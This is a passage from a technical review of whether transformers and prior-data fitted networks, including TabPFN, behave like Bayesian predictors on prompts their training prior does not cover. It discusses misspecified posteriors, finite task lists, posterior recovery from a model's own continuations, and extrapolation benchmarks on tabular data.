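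A Bayes predictor for the three families would not combine them either, since no training function was a sum of two, but it would choose a family for a different reason. On noise-free prompts with well over 20 examples, neither the linear nor the quadratic family fits exactly, while a ReLU network with enough hidden units still does. As the noise goes to zero, the posterior therefore concentrates on the ReLU family, even if a linear function would predict the query better. Choosing the family with the lowest prediction error would sometimes give a different answer. Distinguishing the two rules would require a test family on which the linear or quadratic model predicts clearly better than the ReLU model.

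Wang and colleagues' theory of selection concerns a simpler prior. Each component m has its own typical input μₘ and typical weight vector wₘ, with Gaussian variation around both and noise on the outputs. They start from a formula by Lin and Lee for the predictor with the lowest training loss, in which the relative weight of components a and b changes from πₐ/π_b before the prompt to

(πₐ/π_b) · exp(Ψ_input + Ψ_task).

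The input term favours the component whose typical input is closer to the prompt's inputs. For long prompts whose inputs are centred at μ*, it approaches

(‖μ_b − μ*‖² − ‖μₐ − μ*‖²) / 2s²,

where s² is the variance of the input means within a component. Wang and colleagues' own theorem covers the task term. Under some conditions on the prompt, this term is not negative if wₐ has a lower squared error on the examples than w_b. A component is thus sure to gain weight when it is better on both counts. If the component with the better function has less similar inputs, the theorem does not say which effect wins.

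They illustrated each effect with four components in three dimensions and a ReLU network as the true function. When all components had the same inputs, weight moved toward the component with the lowest error. When they had the same typical weights, weight moved toward the component with the closest inputs. In the experiments with function families, every family has the same input distribution, so only the quality of fit can matter.

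The formula this theory analyses is the exact Bayes predictor, so the theory describes what a misspecified posterior does and cannot count as evidence for best-fit selection over Bayesian inference. The illustrations also evaluate the formula rather than a trained transformer. Selection matters less as the prompt grows, because the posterior weights within every component approach the same least-squares solution and the components end up giving the same answer. That would not happen with families as different as linear functions and ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues themselves interpret their experiments informally as Bayesian inference, in which the posterior can give weight only to tasks from training.

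### Sums of lines and cosines, and extreme frequencies

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained models with one-dimensional inputs on lines through the origin, on cosines b·cos(2πωx), and on an equal mixture of the two. The mixture-trained model predicted well on either family. They then tested weighted sums of a line and a cosine. The model's predictions were reasonable when one component dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they became erratic and did not follow the examples. The model trained only on lines did better in one respect, since its predictions roughly followed the line of best fit. However, later work reports that transformers trained on lines and sines can combine them.

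The erratic predictions are not clear evidence that the model failed to compute a posterior, because an exact posterior over the cosine family could also produce them. A cosine with a high enough frequency and a large enough amplitude can pass as close as desired to almost any finite set of points, and the prior gives some probability to every frequency. Examples from a sum of a line and a cosine therefore lie inside the prior's support. As the assumed noise shrinks toward zero, the exact Bayes predictor would fit the examples with a very fast oscillation and predict wildly between them. With moderate noise, its predictions would be smoother and fit the examples less closely. Yadlowsky and colleagues did not compute a posterior at any noise level, so their result does not distinguish a misspecified posterior from a failed approximation of one. The same difficulty applies to a best fit within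 the family.

The test of extreme frequencies is easier to interpret. The training frequencies came from a gamma distribution with mean 1, which puts fewer than one draw in ten million below 0.01 or above 5. The models handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at more extreme ones.

A cosine with a frequency above 5 belongs to the training family, and the prior gives it positive density. With noise-free examples, a few points normally outweigh the low prior probability, so the exact posterior would concentrate near the right frequency. A search for the best fit within the family would also find it, so neither method explains the network's failure. These prompts were possible under the prior but effectively outside the range the trained network could handle, as were prompts with weights and inputs far larger than those in training.

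### New combinations of familiar features

Panwar and colleagues varied how much the test functions differed from the training functions. They used degree-2 monomials, which are products of two coordinates, such as x₁x₄ or x₂². With 20 input coordinates, there are 210 of these monomials. They chose 20 at random, trained a model on weighted sums of those 20 with Gaussian weights, and tested it on functions in which n of the 20 had been replaced by others.

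The model continued to follow least squares on its original 20 monomials even when all of them had been replaced in the prompt's function. Least squares on the new monomials would have solved the task from 20 examples. With a Gaussian prior and no noise, least squares on the original monomials gives both the best fit within the training family and the limiting posterior mean, so this experiment, like the linear-to-quadratic test, cannot distinguish between the two.

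The transformer's error differs from that of exact least squares near 20 examples. With one monomial replaced, the error of least squares peaked sharply at 20 examples, while the transformer's had no peak. As more monomials were replaced, the least-squares peak grew and the transformer's error began to rise there too. The transformer seems to compute a slightly smoothed version of the least-squares fit, which is more accurate than the exact fit near 20 examples.

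Training on many families changed this behaviour. In 10 dimensions there are 55 monomials, and about 29 billion ways to choose 10 of them. Panwar and colleagues fixed a list of K such sets, with K between 10 and 5,000, and drew each training function from a set on the list. They tested the models on sets not on the list and compared the models with two methods that use all 55 monomials. Least squares needs 55 examples. Lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to zero, needs fewer because only 10 weights are nonzero.

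Models trained on a short list of monomial sets did poorly on new sets. As the list grew, their performance on new sets came to match least squares on all monomials and eventually Lasso. They also became less accurate on the listed sets, until their errors on listed and new sets were the same. By then the models behaved like one trained on all possible sets, which Panwar and colleagues used as a stand-in for the Bayes predictor of the full distribution.

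With a long prompt, the Bayes predictor for the training prior would settle on the listed set of monomials that best explains the outputs. Even in a list of 5,000 sets, the one closest to a new set typically shares only six of its ten monomials, so this predictor would leave roughly 40% of the output's variance unexplained however many examples it had. The best fit from the listed families would do no better. The transformers trained on long lists left much less variance unexplained, so they followed neither description. They behaved as if the prior contained every set of 10 monomials.

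A similar experiment used sums of sines and cosines with 3 of 20 possible frequencies, which gives 1,140 possible sets of frequencies. Once the training list had at least 100 sets, the model was as accurate on new sets as on listed ones. Wurgaft and colleagues distinguish a predictor for the listed tasks from one for the distribution the list was drawn from. The same distinction applies to these experiments, with families in place of single tasks.

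For certain list lengths, the models handled new sets of monomials early in training but later lost the ability, which Panwar and colleagues call forgetting. In noisy 8-dimensional linear regression, they saw the same drift from ridge regression toward the list predictor that Carroll and colleagues describe. It occurred with lists of 2⁷ to 2¹¹ weight vectors but not with 2¹² or more. With lists of 2⁸ to 2¹¹ vectors, larger models forgot more. Whether a network departs from its training posterior can thus depend on when training stops.

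These results probably differ from Wang and colleagues' negative result because different things varied during training. Wang and colleagues added more linear functions to their lists but built them all from the same 20 features. In the monomial experiments, the sets of monomials varied, so a method that could handle any set also reduced the training loss.

### Prompts that change function midway

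A prompt can also contradict the prior by combining two functions that the prior allows separately. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, scaled to the same variance. They deliberately limited each training prompt to a single function, so the test prompts, which began with one function and ended with the other, were new to the models.

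The sequential model trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones. The mixed model trained on linear functions and then on both kinds, and the random model trained on both throughout. In the main test, up to 20 linear examples came before up to 20 quadratic ones, and the query used the quadratic function.

Errors grew with the number of linear examples and shrank with the number of quadratic ones, though each additional quadratic example helped less than the one before. The sequential model recovered fastest and the random model slowest. When the order was reversed and the query was linear, the sequential model did much worse, while the other two performed about the same in either order.

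Rød and colleagues call the persistent influence of the early examples "context stickiness" and did not compare it with any closed-form method. A Bayes predictor for the training prior would show it too. That prior contains only prompts with one function, so the order of the examples carries no information, and the predictor must explain all of them at once. Suppose the prior contains only quadratic functions. Linear outputs are uncorrelated with squared inputs, so the n₁ linear examples pull the estimated weights toward zero, and n₂ quadratic examples recover only a fraction n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of their true size. Leaving out sampling error, the error is

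(n₁ / (n₁ + n₂))²

times that of the zero predictor. After 10 linear examples, it is 0.44 with 5 quadratic examples, 0.25 with 10 and 0.11 with 20. The diminishing returns that Rød and colleagues observed follow directly.

If the prior contains both families, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the smaller total error, usually the one with more examples. With 10 linear and 5 quadratic examples, the predictor would use a linear function and have about 1.4 times the zero predictor's error. Once the quadratic examples outnumbered the linear ones, its error would drop to that of the quadratic-only predictor.

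This explains why the sequential model recovered fastest. It was trained only on quadratic functions in the second half of training, and its weak performance on linear queries suggests that it had largely lost the ability to predict linear functions. Its behaviour is consistent with an effective prior that had become mostly quadratic.

The gap between the mixed and random models is harder to explain this way. Both finished training on equal shares of the two families, so the same Bayes predictor is optimal for both. Yet the mixed model recovered better from long runs of misleading examples. The order of training must have affected the networks' predictions on contradictory prompts, which the training loss does not constrain.

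When there were very few quadratic examples, adding a few linear ones sometimes lowered the sequential model's error, which also conflicts with exact least squares. With one example of each kind in two dimensions, an exact quadratic fit would use both outputs to determine both weights, and the misleading linear output could produce very large errors. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples instead steered the model toward quadratic functions with smaller weights. That would resemble ridge regression, or a posterior that allows for noise, more than an exact fit.

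## Small priors whose exact posterior can be computed

Several tests on unfamiliar function families were hard to interpret because nobody had computed what the exact Bayes predictor would output on the same prompts. The computation is easy when the prior contains a finite number of tasks, and standard sampling methods can handle many other simple models. Researchers can then compare a network with its Bayes predictor on prompts that no task in the prior explains well.

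### Where a misspecified posterior settles

A posterior that excludes the true task still changes as examples arrive. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves for classification that its predictions converge, under two conditions, to those of a single allowed task. This is the task p with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution p₀,

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = E[log p₀(x, y) − log p(x, y)],

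where the average is over examples from p₀. The divergence measures how much log-likelihood p loses per example compared with the truth. Log-likelihoods add up over examples, so the task that loses least pulls ahead of the others at a steady average rate. For linear regression with standard normal inputs and Gaussian noise, the divergence of a weight vector u from the true w is ‖u − w‖²/2σ², which is why the posteriors for finite lists and caps settled on the nearest allowed vector.

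The first condition is that exactly one task has the smallest divergence, and that divergence is finite. If the prior allows coins with a heads probability of 0.4 or 0.6 and the true coin is fair, the two tasks tie, and the posterior swings between them indefinitely. Under a noise-free prior for linear regression, noisy outputs make the divergence infinite for every task. The second condition limits how thinly the prior can spread its probability over very different tasks. A prior over a finite list of tasks always meets this condition.

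Müller and colleagues illustrate the effect with a prior containing two equally likely coins, with heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The true coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. One head and one tail multiply the odds by 8/7, so the log odds grow by an average of ½ ln(8/7), or about 0.067 nats (units of natural logarithm), per toss. If the posterior probability of 0.6 is q, the predicted probability of heads is 0.3 + 0.3q.

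| Tosses | Odds for 0.6 if half are heads | Prediction in that case | Prediction averaged over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 28 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 790 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 630,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The posterior's average prediction reaches the right answer after about 20 tosses and then moves away from it. Its predictions on individual prompts are less accurate than this average suggests. Their root-mean-square error rises from 0.05 before any tosses to 0.094 after ten, because some prompts contain few heads and push the prediction toward 0.3.

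Müller and colleagues describe misspecified Bayesian models as becoming "exponentially worse" with more data. The odds in favour of the wrong task do grow exponentially, but the prediction error levels off at 0.1, the distance from the truth to the nearest allowed coin. They also fitted a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth functions, to a step function. As the number of points rose from 10 to 400, the posterior narrowed around a curve that was too smooth.

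Nagler points out that the theorem applies to the exact posterior, not to a trained network. Training covers only a limited range of prompt lengths, and on longer prompts a network need not behave like the posterior for any prior.

### Steps, sines and lines

Müller and colleagues trained prior-data fitted networks on one-dimensional regression problems with finite priors. Inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, and training prompts had up to 100 examples. The output noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, so every prompt was possible under the prior. For each prior, they tried many network sizes and training settings, kept the network with the lowest training loss, and compared its mean prediction with the exact posterior mean.

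One prior contained only step functions, which jump once from one constant value to another. Given examples from a straight line, both the network and the exact posterior predicted an almost smooth slope. Many steps at different positions were about equally plausible, and their average is a ramp. This smoothness should disappear on long prompts, where the exact posterior would eventually settle on the best single step. For a line that rises from 0 to 1, that step is about 0.25 on the left half and 0.75 on the right.

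A second prior contained the curves 0.2 sin(3πx + s) for 101 values of the offset s. When the examples came from a sine with a different frequency, both the network and the posterior predicted a nearly flat line, because curves with different offsets cancel when averaged. In this case, the flat line is the correct Bayesian response to a prompt that provides little information about the offset, although it resembles a collapse to the zero predictor.

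More examples would not help the Bayes predictor much. For a test curve 0.2 sin(2πx), the closest allowed curve is −0.2 cos(3πx), and its squared error is 98% of the zero predictor's. Halving that curve's height would lower the figure to 74%. A posterior still spread over different offsets can therefore predict better than one concentrated on a single offset, as in the coin example.

The third prior mixed these sines with straight lines of various slopes and heights. Given examples from a sine with a slight slope, the network predicted a sloped sine, which matched the exact posterior. Müller and colleagues present this as a reply to Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose models failed to combine lines and cosines. The two results are compatible because an exact posterior could have produced fast oscillations in the earlier experiment, whereas the single frequency and moderate noise in this one rule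 them out.

However, the posterior can only average the two families. If it puts weight β on one sine and 1 − β on one line, the prediction has β times the sine's height and 1 − β times the line's slope, so it cannot have both the full height of the closest sine and the full slope of the closest line. On longer prompts, one family usually fits better and gets nearly all the weight, so the exact posterior's prediction gets worse.

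On prompts with more examples, the network continued to predict a sloped sine after the exact posterior had moved away from one. Müller and colleagues call this an erroneous approximation of the exact posterior, and they rule out prompt length as the cause because training included prompts of up to 100 examples. But the network's prediction looks better than the posterior's when compared with the function that produced the examples, just as the cap-trained models beat their Bayes predictor on tasks outside the cap.

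As with the caps, training would have done little to correct such a departure, because prompts like these would almost never appear in it. If the closest allowed curve typically misses the true curve by 0.1, the size of the noise, 100 examples are about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times less likely under the allowed curve than under the true one.

As the slope increased, the eight best networks from the search all overestimated the height of the sine compared with the exact posterior. The 100 small networks trained on two points failed more erratically and disagreed with one another. Müller and colleagues attribute the eight networks' shared error to the architecture. On ordinary sloped sines, longer training brought the networks closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns.

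### Where the posterior or the network falls short

Even when some combination of allowed tasks would fit the examples perfectly, the posterior won't necessarily produce that combination. Müller and colleagues extended the step prior to include downward steps and tested it on a bump, a function that steps up and later down. The average of two step functions can reproduce a bump exactly, but both the posterior and the network predicted something much flatter.

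For example, suppose the bump is 0.5 on the middle third of the interval and 0 elsewhere. One allowed task steps from −0.5 up to 0.5 at the start of the bump, and another steps from 0.5 down to −0.5 at its end. Their average is exactly the bump, but each is off by 0.5 on both outer thirds. A single step from 0 up to 0.25 at the start of the bump fits better than either one alone, with a mean squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.17. With noise of 0.1, the log-likelihood favors this step by about six nats per example, so after ten examples the pair that averages to the bump has almost no posterior weight.

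The mirror image of the better step, from 0.25 down to 0 at the end of the bump, fits equally well. If the posterior splits its weight equally between the two steps, it predicts 0.25 in the middle and 0.125 on either side. The posterior weights each task by its own fit, not by how well an average of tasks would fit, so more examples do not lead it to the better combination.

Müller and colleagues used the same step prior and made prompts less likely under it by moving the levels of the examples further apart. On likely prompts, the network's prediction was close to the exact posterior's. On unlikely ones, the network used something like a nearest-neighbour rule, predicting the outputs of nearby examples, although the posterior was still well defined. Unlike a collapse toward the prior, this kind of failure still depends on the examples, and it is more orderly than erratic prediction. The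 evidence is a short series of plots for one network, so it does not establish at what likelihood the change happens or whether networks trained on other priors behave the same way.

Networks can also miss the posterior on quite ordinary prompts. In another experiment, each task was a coin with a heads probability between 0.01 and 0.99, all values equally likely. The test prompts contained only heads. For a uniform prior, the exact probability of another head after n heads is approximately

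(n + 1) / (n + 2),

which is 0.67 after one head and 0.92 after ten. The network's prediction was the same for every n. Ten heads in a row are not rare under this prior, since they make up about 9% of ten-toss prompts.

The cause is the symmetry from which Cannella and colleagues derived their fractional posterior. Without position encodings, the network responds to the proportions of the examples and not to their number, so it gives the same answer to all-heads prompts of every length. If prompt lengths are uniform between 1 and 100, the best such answer is about 0.88. Such a network also could not reproduce the posterior that Müller and colleagues worked out analytically for the 0.3 and 0.6 coins. It gives the same output for five heads in ten tosses as for fifty in a hundred, but the exact posterior odds favor the 0.6 coin by 2 to 1 in the first case and 790 to 1 in the second.

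### A finite list of regression weights

*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* makes the same comparison for linear regression in 20 dimensions. The prior is a list of 5 or 20 weight vectors, each of length √20, with noise of variance 0 or 1. On ordinary noisy prompts, the 12-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of the exact posterior mean than to those of any other method tested, including choosing the best-fitting vector from the list.

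The paper also proves that a transformer can compute this posterior mean exactly. The transformer in the proof calculates each listed vector's error on each example, squares and sums the errors, converts the sums into weights with a softmax, and uses these to average the vectors' predictions. It has no final normalisation, so the result does not conflict with the limit on output size in GPT-2-style models.

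The distribution-shift tests multiplied the weights or the inputs by factors between 0.33 and 3, or added a fixed vector of length up to 1 to every weight vector. If the true vector is αw, where w is on the list, the exact posterior eventually concentrates on w at its original length, just as the posterior for a cap keeps a length of 1. Its error is (1 − α)², excluding noise and after dividing by 20.

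| Weights multiplied by | Zero predictor | Posterior mean, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |

Least squares would have no error in any of these rows once a noise-free prompt has 20 examples. The Bayes predictor has four times the zero predictor's error when the weights shrink to a third of their original size. Adding a vector of length ε to the weights increases the Bayes predictor's error by only ε²/20, or 0.05 at the largest shift tested.

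The transformer behaved much like the posterior mean in both weight tests, whereas Garg and colleagues' model handled tripled weights well. The Bayesian account predicts this difference because the Bayes predictor for a short list of weight vectors depends on the lengths of those vectors, while least squares can fit weights of any length. The two networks have the same type of architecture but respond to scaled weights in opposite ways because their priors differ.

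When the inputs are scaled, the true vector stays on the list, and the exact posterior should concentrate on it at any scale. At a noise variance of 1, each example favours the true vector over a perpendicular one by about 20κ² nats on average, where κ is the factor on the inputs. This comes to 180 nats when the inputs triple and about 2 when they shrink to a third. The transformer worked to some extent at factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2 but not at much larger ones, and it was more sensitive to scaling than the posterior mean. Its prior cannot explain this failure. The network apparently learned a version of the posterior formula that works only for inputs of roughly the usual size.

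The evidence is weaker for shifted prompts than for ordinary ones, because for shifted prompts the paper only compares plots of the two methods' errors and does not measure the distance between their predictions. Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on individual prompts, so the result is consistent with the transformer computing the posterior mean for scaled weights but does not prove that it does.

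### Recovering the posterior from a model's own continuations

Even identical predictions would leave the network's prior undetermined, since different posteriors can have the same mean. Aswadi and colleagues therefore use predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics that recovers a distribution over tasks. It needs a network that outputs a full probability distribution. For linear regression, they divided the range of outputs into 256 bins and trained the network to predict the bin. The procedure is as follows:

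1. Start with a prompt, or with no examples at all.
2. Draw a random input, sample an output from the network's prediction and add the pair to the sequence. Repeat this many times.
3. Fit least squares to the completed sequence. The result is one sampled weight vector.
4. Repeat the whole process to obtain many samples.

Samples that start from a prompt come from the network's implicit posterior, and samples that start from nothing come from its implicit prior.

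The prior with the 0.3 and 0.6 coins shows why this works. An exact Bayes predictor that generates its own tosses updates its posterior on each one as new evidence. A few early heads make further heads more likely, and the posterior gradually concentrates on one coin. The long-run share of heads is close to 0.3 in some sequences and close to 0.6 in others, with the two kinds occurring in proportion to the posterior weights at the start.

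For a network that only approximates Bayesian inference, this interpretation requires its predictions to be coherent over time. A common sufficient condition is that they form a martingale, meaning the current prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by the probability the network gives each outcome. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5. If it would move to 0.6 after a head and 0.4 after a tail, it meets this condition. If it would move to 0.6 and 0.5, it fails, and its continuations do not represent a fixed belief about the coin. Weaker conditions also suffice, but Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of them for their networks. They note that earlier tests found violations of the martingale property in large language models.

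They applied the method to prompts whose task was not on the training list. The networks were trained on linear regression with 8-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.25. When the list had 8 weight vectors, the recovered prior matched it. After a prompt of 8 examples from a listed task, the recovered posterior matched the exact posterior for the list. After a prompt from a new weight vector drawn from a Gaussian, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the list nor the one for the full Gaussian distribution.

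Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot decide between them. The network may follow neither posterior on such prompts, or it may violate the conditions for the method, in which case the samples do not represent any posterior.

The finite length of the continuations could also contribute. Each completed sequence had 64 pairs, of which 8 came from the prompt and 56 from the network, and least squares used all of them. Suppose that the network is exactly Bayesian for its list and settles on the listed vector u, while the prompt came from w. The fitted vector is then, on average, about

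u + (w − u)/8.

For a typical new task, this shifts the estimate by around 0.1 per coordinate, while the noise scatters it by about 0.06. Even a perfect Bayes predictor would therefore not match the exact posterior for the list. On listed tasks the shift disappears, because u and w are normally the same.

Aswadi and colleagues also studied urns with 12 colours of ball and Markov chains with 10 states. In both problems, unlisted tasks gave results similar to listed ones. The prompt made up only 6% of the completed sequence for urns and 2% for Markov chains, compared with 12.5% in regression. This fits this explanation, although the problems differ in many other ways. Fitting least squares to the generated pairs alone would remove the shift and show how much of the mismatch remains.

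A cleaner version of this test would provide direct evidence on the dispute over implicit priors. If the recovered posterior on an unlisted task concentrated on the nearest listed vector, the network would be using its training prior even where it is misspecified. If the posterior resembled the Gaussian posterior in both centre and spread, that would support a broader implicit prior. Incoherent continuations would suggest that the network predicts outputs without maintaining a stable posterior over tasks.

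As the list of tasks grows, the recovered posterior moves from the exact posterior for the list toward the Gaussian posterior, on both listed and unlisted tasks. With 32 tasks, it first moved toward the Gaussian posterior during training, then back to the one for the list. For the urns, the recovered posterior shifted with list size, but the predictions on the same 16-ball prompts showed no visible shift. The method can therefore detect differences that comparing predictions misses, at least when its assumptions hold.

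### Networks that output a full posterior

A more direct approach is to train a network to output the posterior over tasks itself. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to read a dataset and a second network to turn random noise into samples of a statistical model's unknown parameters. They trained a separate system for each of several statistical models. They compared the samples with the analytical posterior where one exists, and otherwise with the results of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method.

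The agreement score comes from a classifier trained to tell the network's samples from the reference samples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. The table also gives the best score among several variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior separately for each dataset.

| Statistical model | Network, synthetic data | Network, real data | Best variational method, synthetic data | Best variational method, real data |
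|---|---|---|---|---|
| generalised linear models | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| factor analysis | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The real data came from 17 public tables rather than from the prior, so they also test the network on unfamiliar prompts. The reference sampler uses the same statistical model as the network's training data, so a low score means the network's output is close to that model's posterior, even if that model is wrong for the table. For generalised linear models, which include linear regression, agreement was as good on real data as on synthetic data.

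For factor analysis and Gaussian mixtures, which model data using hidden factors or clusters, the network agreed less well with the reference on real data than on synthetic data. The variational methods, which are fitted afresh to each dataset, agreed better on real data. The network's decline therefore probably reflects unfamiliar data rather than posteriors that are harder to approximate. The network still had the best score in all three rows. In separate tests with controlled shifts in the data distribution, Reuter and colleagues found that its performance was relatively stable under small shifts and got steadily worse as the shifts grew.

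The meaning of such a decline depends on the reference. A sampler given the new distribution shows how much any method could learn from the data, and a network can fall short of it just because it still uses its training prior. Comparing the network with a sampler that keeps the training prior shows whether the network still performs the inference it was trained for. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trains networks on many priors and tests them on priors whose parameters lie inside or outside the training range. It makes the choice of reference explicit by using four Bayesian references that differ in both their inference algorithm and the information they receive at test time.

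## Tabular prediction models on data their prior does not cover

Reuter and colleagues could check their networks against a slow but accurate sampler, but no sampler can provide that check for TabPFN, the best-known family of prior-data fitted networks. Yet the question of unfamiliar data matters most in practice for these models. A TabPFN model takes a table in which one column is known for some rows and missing for others, and fills in the missing values in a single pass without changing its parameters. The complete rows are the examples in its prompt, and the other columns are the inputs. The latest version was trained only on synthetic tables, but people use these models for clinical risk, credit scoring and machine maintenance.

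### A prior made of random causal models

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's technical report on that version, describes how the program behind the prior produces one training table:

1. It draws the numbers of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random graph of variables, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The arrows never form a loop.
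3. For each row, it fills the variables that have no incoming arrows with random values. It then computes every other variable from those pointing to it, using randomly chosen functions and noise.
4. It picks some variables as input columns and one as the output, then post-processes the table.

Such a graph, together with its functions and noise, is a structural causal model. The output may cause some inputs and be an effect of others, and the variables not used as inputs or output act as hidden causes.

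In the small regression problems, a task was a vector of 20 numbers and ridge regression gave the exact posterior mean. Here a task includes a graph, a set of functions and the hidden variables. Training needs only samples from this prior, whereas a conventional Bayesian method would have to search all the graphs and functions that might explain a table. In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) call it unthinkable to approximate this posterior with traditional methods. It is therefore hard to tell what caused a large error on a real table. The prior may fit the table badly, the network may be far from the posterior, or the table may contain too little information.

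### Real tables and the prior's support

The same position paper, several of whose authors develop TabPFN, lists as a limitation that the support of such a prior is less well defined than in other Bayesian methods. The prior is a program, and nobody has a formula for the probability it gives to a particular table. Formal support may not be very informative, because noise in every column would give almost any numerical table positive density. Whether similar tables were common in training matters more in practice.

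Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, tried to measure how well such priors cover real datasets. They left out TabPFN because its generator is not public, and studied four similar models, two with released generators and two whose generators they rebuilt from published descriptions. They summarised each table by 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells, the skew of the columns and how strongly single columns predict the output. For each generator, they took 1,024 synthetic tables and drew a ball around each one, reaching to its fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour. They counted a real dataset as covered if it fell inside at least one ball.

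TabICLv2's generator covers the most datasets, 22 of the 38 classification datasets in the TabArena benchmark, while the rebuilt TabSwift generator covers none. These counts depend heavily on the size of the balls, which is set here by the fifth nearest neighbour. TabICLv2 covers 14 datasets if the first neighbour is used instead, and 32 if the twentieth is used. The ranking of the generators is more reliable than any estimate of how much real data lies inside a prior. None of the four generators produces missing values, which are common in real tables.

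Models whose priors covered the real datasets more closely tended to predict better, but mostly because TabICLv2 had both the closest coverage and the best predictions. The association largely disappeared once Zhao and colleagues subtracted each model's average closeness to the datasets. Two experiments give a cleaner comparison because they kept the network fixed and changed only the prior. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) found substantial differences in performance between priors. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that statistical similarity between synthetic and real tables only partly explains these differences.

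Müller and colleagues write in the position paper that Bayesian prediction fundamentally requires support in the prior and that their networks generally inherit this requirement. They add that the networks sometimes generalise beyond the support and sometimes approximate the posterior poorly within it, and that understanding when and why the approximation fails is an open challenge. The small regressors did both, succeeding beyond wide caps and failing on shrunken inputs.

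### Accuracy on real data and on known functions

In training tables, the labelled rows and the queries also usually come from the same source, but in real applications their sources can differ. For example, a hospital may want predictions for a kind of patient that its records do not contain. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) assembled 142 real datasets and split each one at random, by time or by group, depending on its use. A group split keeps all rows from one hospital or customer on the same side.

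The tabular networks did best on small tables and random splits. They trailed tuned tree-based models and conventional neural networks on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. In a regression on dataset properties, only these two properties significantly predicted a worse rank for the best tabular network. Splitting by time had no significant effect after controlling for table size, so a difference between labelled rows and queries is not enough to predict failure. The grouped-data result is uncertain for TabPFN-2.6, which improved substantially when Purucker and colleagues turned off their own preprocessing of the group column.

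Poor accuracy can also result from a broad prior. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, whose prior over smooth functions is explicit. One test used Griewank, a standard test function shaped like a rippled bowl, with 10 inputs. Given 100 nearly noise-free examples, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 1% of the outputs' standard deviation, compared with 51% for TabPFN. With 400 examples, the errors were 0.7% and 10%. On another test function, Rosenbrock, TabPFN was more accurate at 400 examples, with an error of 10.5% compared with 34% for the Gaussian process.

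TabPFN predicted the Griewank function inaccurately, but with 100 examples its 95% intervals were about 2.3 standard deviations wide, and few outputs fell far outside them. A posterior spread over many kinds of function would also give inaccurate predictions with wide intervals, so the error does not look like an erratic failure. However, nobody can check whether TabPFN's predictions match the exact posterior.

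### Exact rules beyond the range of a table

A harder test uses tables in which the inputs determine every output, without noise. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 school word problems and 14 competition problems into small programs. One pricing program, for instance, computes p(1 − d)(1 + t) from a price p, a discount d and a tax rate t. Each program computed the outputs for 2,048 rows of varied inputs. The main tests used 128 of these rows, 102 as labelled examples and 26 as queries.

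The queries were a random sample of rows in the random split and the rows with the largest outputs in the extrapolation split. On the school problems, 96% of the extrapolation queries had a true output above every labelled one. The inputs shifted less, with 82% of the queries keeping every main input within its labelled range. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of predictions that round to the right whole number, and also computed R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the queries' true outputs. Predicting the queries' own mean would give an R² of 0. The table shows results for the 100 school problems.

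| Method | Exact answers, random split | Exact answers, extrapolation | Median R², extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| least squares | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| symbolic regression | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

On the random split, TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.999. R² can be this high with few exact answers because it measures error relative to the spread of the outputs. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 32 and every prediction is too high by 1, R² is 0.999 even though no answer is exact. An R² of 0.76 means a much larger typical error, about half the standard deviation of the queries' outputs. Even so, TabPFN v2.5 was the only one of the nine tabular methods with a positive median in extrapolation. It followed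 the trend upwards, which decision trees cannot do because their predictions never exceed the largest labelled output. But it gave no exact answers on 70 of the 100 problems.

The labelled rows usually contained enough information to extrapolate from. Symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas, answered every extrapolation query correctly on 72 problems, while TabPFN v2.5 did so on 2. GPT-OSS-120B, an older open-weight language model given the rows as text, reached 39.2%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tabular networks have the wrong inductive bias, meaning that they favour the wrong rules among those that fit the data. Arithmetic formulas generated these tables, which gives symbolic regression an advantage similar to the Gaussian process's on Griewank.

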